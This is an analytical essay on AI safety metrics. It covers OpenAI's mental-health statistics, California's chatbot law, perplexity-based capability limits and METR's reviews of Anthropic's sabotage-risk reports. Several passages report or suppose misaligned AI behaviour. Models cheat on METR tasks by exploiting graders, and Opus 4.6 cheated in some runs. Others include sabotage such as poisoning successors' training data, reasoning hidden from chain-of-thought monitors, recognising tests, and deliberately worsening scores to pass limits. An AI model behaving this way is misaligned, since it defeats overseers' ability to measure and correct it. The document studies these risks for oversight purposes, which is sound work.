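The day after OpenAI's post, the New York Times ran an essay by Adler, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks earlier, Altman had announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler wanted evidence that the problems had been mitigated. He called the new statistics a small step but objected that OpenAI had left out earlier figures that would show whether things had improved.

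OpenAI had published a comparison of its answers over time, but its figures for users, 0.07% and 0.15%, covered a single period. The 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis in October would be alarming if the share had been 0.03% in January, and reassuring if it had been 0.15%.

Adler proposed regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data this way. He conceded that such reports are imperfect. They would help only if OpenAI kept its definitions stable or recalculated old figures whenever it changed them, but OpenAI warned in October that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones".

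Georgetown Law (2025) raised the same concern and added that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or committed to regular updates. It also questioned how independent the clinicians were. More than 170 clinicians from a network that OpenAI set up had written ideal answers, rated models or advised on the approach. Their involvement probably improved the answers, but it isn't an audit, because OpenAI chose the experts and the questions and reported no outside examination of the logs or calculations.

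OpenAI acknowledged much of this uncertainty. It called the prevalence figures initial estimates that might "change materially" and said the conversations were hard to detect. But the 65% to 80% claim appears under the post's title without any of these cautions.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the August version of GPT-5 a score of 68.8% on emotional reliance. The October addendum, published 16 days earlier, gave the same version 50.7%. Its failure rate therefore appeared to drop from 49% to 31%, although the model was the same. The test or the grader probably changed, and a reader who compared scores from the two documents would have mistaken the difference for progress.

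The same November document reported that the new GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model in two areas. Its mental health score was 88.3%, down from 94.4%, so its failure rate had roughly doubled. On emotional reliance, the failure rate rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI called both changes slight. Early measurements in real conversations suggested a small improvement on mental health and worse performance on emotional reliance, but undesired answers were too rare for either result to be reliable.

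In 2026 OpenAI moved to tests in which a simulated user keeps the conversation going and reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that 99.9% of the model's replies complied with policy on mental health, 96.3% on emotional reliance and 91.3% on self-harm. These are shares of replies, so if failures were independent, about 60% of ten-reply conversations on self-harm would contain at least one. Failures probably cluster, which would lower that number. The simulated users are also deliberately difficult. OpenAI found no increase in undesired answers in live testing and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

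When OpenAI released the related GPT-5.5 model, the blogger thezvi objected to this approach in *GPT 5.5*. He argued that the scores measure only whether the model broke OpenAI's policy, while the most important question is whether the response helps or harms the user.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, and reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. This figure is even harder to interpret than the earlier ones because the post gives no starting level. A rise from 60% to 90% safe and a rise from 20% to 30% are both 50% improvements, but the first would cut unsafe responses by three quarters and the second by only an eighth.

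In August, OpenAI added tests specifically for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with its next flagship model in September, cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, and that the results for under-18s do not estimate how often bad answers occur in typical use. Neither the February nor the May update includes a new estimate of how many users are in distress, and OpenAI appears not to have published one since October 2025, which leaves open Adler's question about whether things are getting better.

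### What California will collect from 2027

California will soon require some figures every year under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed two weeks before OpenAI's post. The law applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It names no products, but it could well cover a general chatbot that people also use for company.

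From 1 July 2027, an operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

- how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The office will post data from these reports online. The law does not weight the referrals by severity or require anyone independent to check them.

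The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because, like a count of agent incidents, it rises when detection improves. An operator that detects nothing would report zero, and one that is helping more people may appear to have a worse problem.

The number of users or conversations would help as a denominator, but the report may include "only the information listed" in the law, and that number is not listed. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but does not require them to report the results. An operator could still publish the denominator and the results elsewhere.

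According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. The second count would have been especially useful, because it concerns the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's. That version also required regular audits by an independent third party. The final law includes neither the counts nor the audits.

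The law is enforced through private lawsuits. Someone injured by a violation can seek a court order and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. A court would decide whether the operator had, for example, maintained the required protocol. The law sets no target for referrals, so the reported number cannot by itself put an operator in breach.

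## Capability figures: log-perplexity, time horizons and research automation

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity (lower is better) of its models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. AI companies usually keep such scores secret. OpenAI's scores appear in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits on how capable models may become.

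Companies usually want good scores to advertise their models, but such a limit would give them a reason to prefer worse ones, because they would have promised to stop at a certain score.

### What log-perplexity measures

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To test it, the developer uses held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and records the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. Log-perplexity averages these results:

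log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability given to the correct token)

where N is the number of tokens. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss when they measure it after the first stage of training. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 80% and 20%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, and their average is 0.84. Perplexity itself is e raised to that power, here about 2.3. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

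OpenAI's scores look close together, and converting them back into probabilities makes them easier to interpret. The last column shows the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
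| Recent model | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because predictable text takes less space to store. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) measured how many bits per character models needed to compress text and found that their average benchmark scores were almost linearly related to this number. However, Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) notes that perplexity tracks performance on practical tasks in some settings but not in others.

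Pachocki argues from past models. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, and models scoring below 0.8 made large advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. He acknowledged that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to set limits, since a limit has to be set before the ability it is meant to restrain appears.

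The best possible score is also unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the best possible score on OpenAI's test were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 17%. Pachocki expects small gains near the best possible score to bring larger jumps in intelligence, according to Mint's *Explained*.

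### What OpenAI proposed

Pachocki wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models, and on how to challenge each developer's argument that its model is safe, before anyone uses them.

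The commitment still lacks most of its terms, so no company could keep or break it yet. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but he did not propose that range as the limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit and no date. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters reporting relayed in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Davidmanheim recounts that several OpenAI employees told critics the company was not making a specific proposal.

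There may be little time to settle the terms. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, analysed the 13 scores in OpenAI's post. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. This forecast is shaky because the new rate comes from only a few models released over less than a year.

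### Comparing two companies

OpenAI's scores are averages per token, so they depend on how finely a company divides its text. A model that predicts small fragments has an easier task each time but has to do it more often. Dividing by the average number of bytes in a token (a byte stores one ordinary English letter) puts both models on the same scale:

log-perplexity per byte = log-perplexity per token / average bytes per token

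Here are two invented models tested on the same text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Average bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Log-perplexity per byte | 0.190 | 0.182 |

Model B predicts the text better, even though Model A has a lower loss per token. On a million bytes, Model A makes 250,000 predictions with a total loss of 190,000, while Model B makes about 227,000 predictions with a total loss of about 182,000.

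The choice of unit would decide which company has to stop. A limit of 0.78 per token would stop only A, while a limit of 0.185 per byte would stop only B. A company that could choose the unit would be much like a bank that sets its own risk weights.

Only one direct comparison between companies is public so far. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's held-out text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported 0.819, which it described as close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are comparable because both use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said other companies might need to report bits per byte. Dividing the figures in the table's last row by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives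 bits per byte, so Model A's 0.190 becomes 0.274.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own curve on 4 December. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had suspected that an unredacted METR review of Anthropic already contained such scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the release as a response in kind to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he also cautioned that each company had used its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Converting both curves to bytes would not make the heights comparable, because one company's test text may be easier to predict than the other's.

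### Choosing the test text and keeping it secret

OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code, the Hindustan Times reports. Private code is useful here because it is less likely to appear in the web pages and books a model trains on. OpenAI was already keeping its internal code out of training data when it built GPT-4.5, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

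Even a small leak can matter. Suppose a model's true score is 0.80, but 5% of the test text was in its training data and it can recite that part almost perfectly. Its measured score would be about 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, which is the score of the model that, by Pachocki's account, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Under a limit, a company would have no reason to leak the text on purpose, because a leak makes its model look more capable. But an accidental leak could trigger the limit for a weaker model, or put a false bend in the curve.

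Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is worried the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small. OpenAI also switched to a different tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, so its earliest and latest scores may not use the same unit, but that switch does not explain a bend in 2026. A change in the training data might explain it better. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on much more code, their scores on a code test could improve faster than their general ability. Testing the same 13 models on ordinary prose would help settle the question.

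A shared perplexity limit would require someone to supply text that every developer can be tested on but none can train on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could do this fairly easily. They are probably right about collecting the text, but keeping it secret is harder, because testing requires either giving developers the text or giving the third party access to their unreleased models.

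### What later training adds

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as solving problems or writing code. This can make a model much more capable without changing its log-perplexity. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models and Anthropic's capability score, which is based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

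| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, the capability score rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in pretraining loss.

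Anthropic chose and calculated the scores it used to argue against a competitor's proposal, but others reach the same conclusion without them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. Pachocki himself also listed this problem.

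Pachocki would still have a reason to limit pretraining, because he thinks later training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has, so a better base model lets later training achieve more. If he is right, a limit on log-perplexity would eventually slow all other progress. Larsen and his co-authors at the forecasting group AI Futures Project are unsure. They think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably find ways to build smarter models despite the limit.

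Kaplan also expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with automatic scoring) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A flawed environment can reward a model for getting a high score without doing the task.

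He supports this with Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four models and Kaplan warns that models are getting better at recognising tests. He also concedes that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. That makes chain-of-thought monitoring less useful, one of Pachocki's main reasons for proposing limits.

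### Making a score worse on purpose

A company close to a limit could try to raise its model's log-perplexity without making the model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. It gives every token containing Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text would make the model's log-perplexity infinite. The model would then satisfy any limit, even though it could still be extremely capable.

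A company could pass with a less obvious trick. Suppose its model scores 0.68 and the minimum is 0.70. The company makes the model always reserve 4% of its probability for meaningless tokens. Every correct token then gets 96% of its former probability, which adds −ln(0.96), or 0.041, to the score. The model now scores 0.721 and passes. The company can program the finished product to ignore those tokens, so users would notice no difference.

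An auditor could catch this by inspecting the model's predictions. Larsen and colleagues want technically skilled auditors to read the training code and data, and possibly to train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They also think an honest auditor might sometimes not know what to conclude. For example, a company might have a good engineering reason to change its tokenizer or to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could alter the score.

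Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that a company could surely raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy on a known test set, but thought pretraining perplexity was still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues also consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because there is at least a number to check.

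### The case for publishing it anyway

Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and urged other companies to do the same, calling perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, was not sure perplexity was the right measure for a limit but thought it much better than computing power alone, because AI companies are learning to get more from the same computation. Kaplan's post offers some support for this. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a limit at that level would have missed them.

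Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish its scores, even if nobody can compare them between companies yet. A sudden bend in one company's curve would still be informative, as long as the company kept the same test text and tokenizer.

Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple version of the limit, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Their main worry is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company later broke the limit, or the industry relaxed it, those unused methods could produce a sudden jump in capability. Rivals could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues still think a delay is worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good. Stein-Perlman prefers to limit computing power or to make companies wait before they use a new model.

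Kaplan would track pretraining loss, capability after all training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers and evaluators already publish figures for capability after training and for the speedup in AI research, but both have proved difficult to interpret.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability after all training. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which METR researcher David Rein discusses in AXRP's *47* (2026). The model may finish such a task much faster than a person would, or run all night and fail. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the horizon may not apply to other kinds of work.

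In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if runs involving cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks its answer.

The effect is easy to reproduce with an invented model. Suppose it attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the odds of success halve each time the length of a task doubles, so that

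50% time horizon = task length × (successes / failures)

| Cheating counts as | Successes | Failures | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 4 | 6 | 40% | 10.7 hours |
| Nothing (run excluded) | 4 | 3 | 57% | 21.3 hours |
| Success | 7 | 3 | 70% | 37.3 hours |

The logs are the same in all three rows. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest.

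Counting cheating as failure shows how much work the model completes without cheating, which is what an employer would want to know. But it probably understates the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success probably overstates ability, because exploiting a faulty checker may be much easier than doing the task. Excluding these runs gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats about as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it could not. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding those runs removes mostly failures and makes the estimate too high.

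METR considered none of the three values robust. It had said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the 71-hour and 270-hour figures can't be relied on. The 11.3-hour figure is within the reliable range, but it depends entirely on treating every instance of cheating as an inability to do the task.

A commitment based on time horizons would therefore need to fix the scoring rule in advance. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold on one rule and well above it on the other two. Under the rule that gives the lowest estimate, a model that cheats more appears less capable and so further from needing those safeguards. The commitment would also need to fix the success rate, because under the simplified assumption above, the horizon at 80% success is a quarter of the horizon at 50%.

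METR could reduce the confusion by publishing the shares of honest successes, failures and cheated runs for each range of task lengths. Readers could then apply their own rule for counting cheated runs and see whether the model cheats mostly on the tasks that are hardest for it.

### How much of its research Claude leads

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans may still supervise work that Claude leads. In the same month, the company said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress attributable to AI. Anthropic treats such a doubling as a threshold, which would be reached if AI regularly made it possible to achieve in one year the progress that would otherwise take two.

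The first figure suggests that AI has begun to take over the research, while the second suggests that it has not yet changed the speed of progress very much. Both can be true because one is a share of the work and the other is a rate of progress. If AI leads a share *s* of the work and makes that part *k* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

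| Share led by AI | Overall speed if that work is 3 times faster | Overall speed if that work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 26% | 1.21 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 4.00 |

If the 26% is a share of working time and people do the rest without help from AI, research would go only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude finished its share instantly. But people probably do get help from AI with the rest. If Claude's share went three times faster and the remaining 74% went one and a half times faster, research overall would go 1.72 times as fast. With the same speedup in Claude's share, the remaining work would have to go about 1.8 times as fast for the overall pace to double. The index doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the remaining work, so it could stay at 26% while the pace of research passed the threshold.

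Claude's share of tasks can also grow without anyone finishing earlier. Suppose a team used to complete 100 tasks a month and now adds 35 that Claude leads, such as extra tests that nobody had time for. Claude's share is then 26%, but the original 100 tasks take as long as before. The extra tests may be useful, though probably less so than the work the team chose to do first. Faster work also may not speed up progress if researchers have to wait for computer chips to run their experiments.

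The words "sustained" and "attributable" make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic's 26% is for August, and any effect on finished models could take months to appear. Attribution is harder still to establish, because hiring people and buying chips also speed up progress. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, twice as fast. If it would have risen by 25 points a year with more staff and chips but no AI, AI has made progress only 1.2 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

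OpenAI's curve has the same ambiguity. Its log-perplexity has fallen seven times faster since February, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal. Outsiders cannot check that attribution or Anthropic's finding that AI has not caused a doubling.

Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate who had led the work. A Claude model might be too generous to Claude, or might take a confident project summary as evidence that its author had led the project. The February figure is somewhat reassuring. The model credited Claude with leading less than 1% of that month's work, so it can't have wrongly credited Claude with more than that. If Anthropic used the same model and instructions for both months, a constant bias toward Claude would not explain the rise to 26%. This reasoning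 fails if Anthropic changed the rating model, or if Claude wrote more of the August records.

Human researchers could test the ratings by judging a random sample of projects without seeing the model's answers. Someone outside the company could also write the questions, as a reader suggested in a comment on a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about a possible survey of AI companies' engineers. To measure the effect on speed, Anthropic could randomly assign some projects to teams that work without Claude for a few weeks and compare how much each group finishes. It may be reluctant to slow its researchers, and a few weeks would miss effects that take a year to appear. But the comparison would separate the effect of AI from that of new staff and chips, which a share of work rated by Claude cannot do.

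## Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can't tell from public information whether Claude really led 26% of Anthropic's research, or how much faster that research now goes. They would need to see the company's records. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few evaluators see their records, on terms negotiated individually.

An evaluator with this kind of access can do three jobs. It can review the developer's argument that a model is safe and judge whether the evidence supports it. It can re-measure the figures by running tests or reading logs itself, as BDO did with Citi's loans. Or it can determine whether the developer complied with a commitment, if the commitment has definite terms and the evaluator has authority to rule on it. An evaluator who only reviews the argument can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from a figure, but will often miss that the figure itself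 is wrong.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also gave three general reasons for thinking sabotage unlikely: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

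A small METR team received a draft on 20 August 2025. The team saw the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, samples of earlier test data, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 was below one of the company's capability thresholds. METR also sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, for example, that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning.

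Anthropic first answered the checklist by saying that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down suspicious thoughts may learn to stop writing them but still act on them.

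METR wanted to verify the checklist answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before it published, whose account broadly matched the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

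METR agreed that the risk was low and accepted Anthropic's conclusion on each of the nine pathways. It accepted the claim about unreliability and mostly accepted the other two general claims. It mainly objected that a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without ever reasoning about it in writing, so the absence of such a goal from its written reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. It also suspected that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

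An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. Readers of the published review therefore can't see many of METR's original objections.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. Two redacted items, the growth in computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1, did matter to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had shared on these points.

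### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and revised its report after seeing METR's first draft. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the reasoning.

METR accepted three of Anthropic's four general claims. It was uncertain about the remaining one, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model could probably recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, but METR had not run or checked the two models in the same way.

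METR also wanted Anthropic to monitor much more of its internal use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Monitoring covered about 10% of this use. If that were a random sample of sessions, it would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of completely missing a behaviour that occurred in five sessions. A company that reports finding no incidents should therefore also report how much it monitored.

Some of the most informative material came from private correspondence. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of its training environments. Staff had done a basic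 check of those by hand, and METR downgraded its objection.

Anthropic redacted five passages. It labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four was only commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm and given the public little information about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself.

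METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the other facts it shared only in correspondence. This is a large gap, because a company that leaves an awkward fact out of its report from the start does not have to justify redacting it.

Anthropic also checked METR's review before publication. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. Under the pilot's terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. But METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it never appeared.

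### The survey of 16 employees

In its other risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

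METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how the answers changed after Anthropic contacted the five people whose first answers implied a higher risk.

| | Already possible | Likely within three months | Chance below 50% | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| After follow-up | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

Anthropic reported that none of the survey participants believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR had written that all five changed their answers, but it later learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR repeated the count because it was reviewing an argument based on the survey, not the individual replies.

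The lowest option on the form was a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result would not show that the risk was very low. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether a higher safety level applied. METR thought this might encourage reassuring answers, and that following up only with people who gave worrying answers might do the same. It had read summaries of the follow-up conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure.

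Sixteen is also a small sample. Even if all 16 had said no and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to 17% of the relevant staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/16)).

METR also objected to inferring "low risk" from "cannot fully automate research". If AI wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. Anthropic's separate threshold of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress would cover that case.

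METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own testing and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model, and there is none for a model that the company uses only internally.

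METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May, one of the report as METR received it and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the missing answer. METR recommends the first. In the second, METR mentions the mistake only in a footnote and an appendix, and in the main text it finds no fault with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

### What the companies promised in September

These reviews depended on Anthropic's goodwill. In September 2026, the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Amodei also said outsiders could verify that Anthropic was following its safety commitments, according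 to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access".

The companies were less generous in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Both companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one idea was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

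An evaluator can lose some control of a report even if its conclusions don't change. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack before it was published, and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main findings remained. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

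### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, desks and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluator.

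| Tier | Access | Publication | Named example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require limited redactions | None yet |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The permitted redactions cover customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. In the spring, Anthropic could veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, but it no longer can.

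These terms largely fulfil Amodei's promise for METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has a much weaker position because it can't publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic says it wants approval rights while new evaluators learn how its models work. A right to comment would be enough to catch beginners' mistakes, though there is a stronger case for some secrecy about weapons than about most subjects.

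METR also cannot see model architecture, which a safety reviewer sometimes needs to know. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that Opus 4 did not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible tokens, because a model that did might reason without writing anything down. A company can confirm this without sharing the model's design, but then METR has to trust the answer without being able to check it.

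Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners is fair as far as the desks and laptops go, but Anthropic chose METR.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

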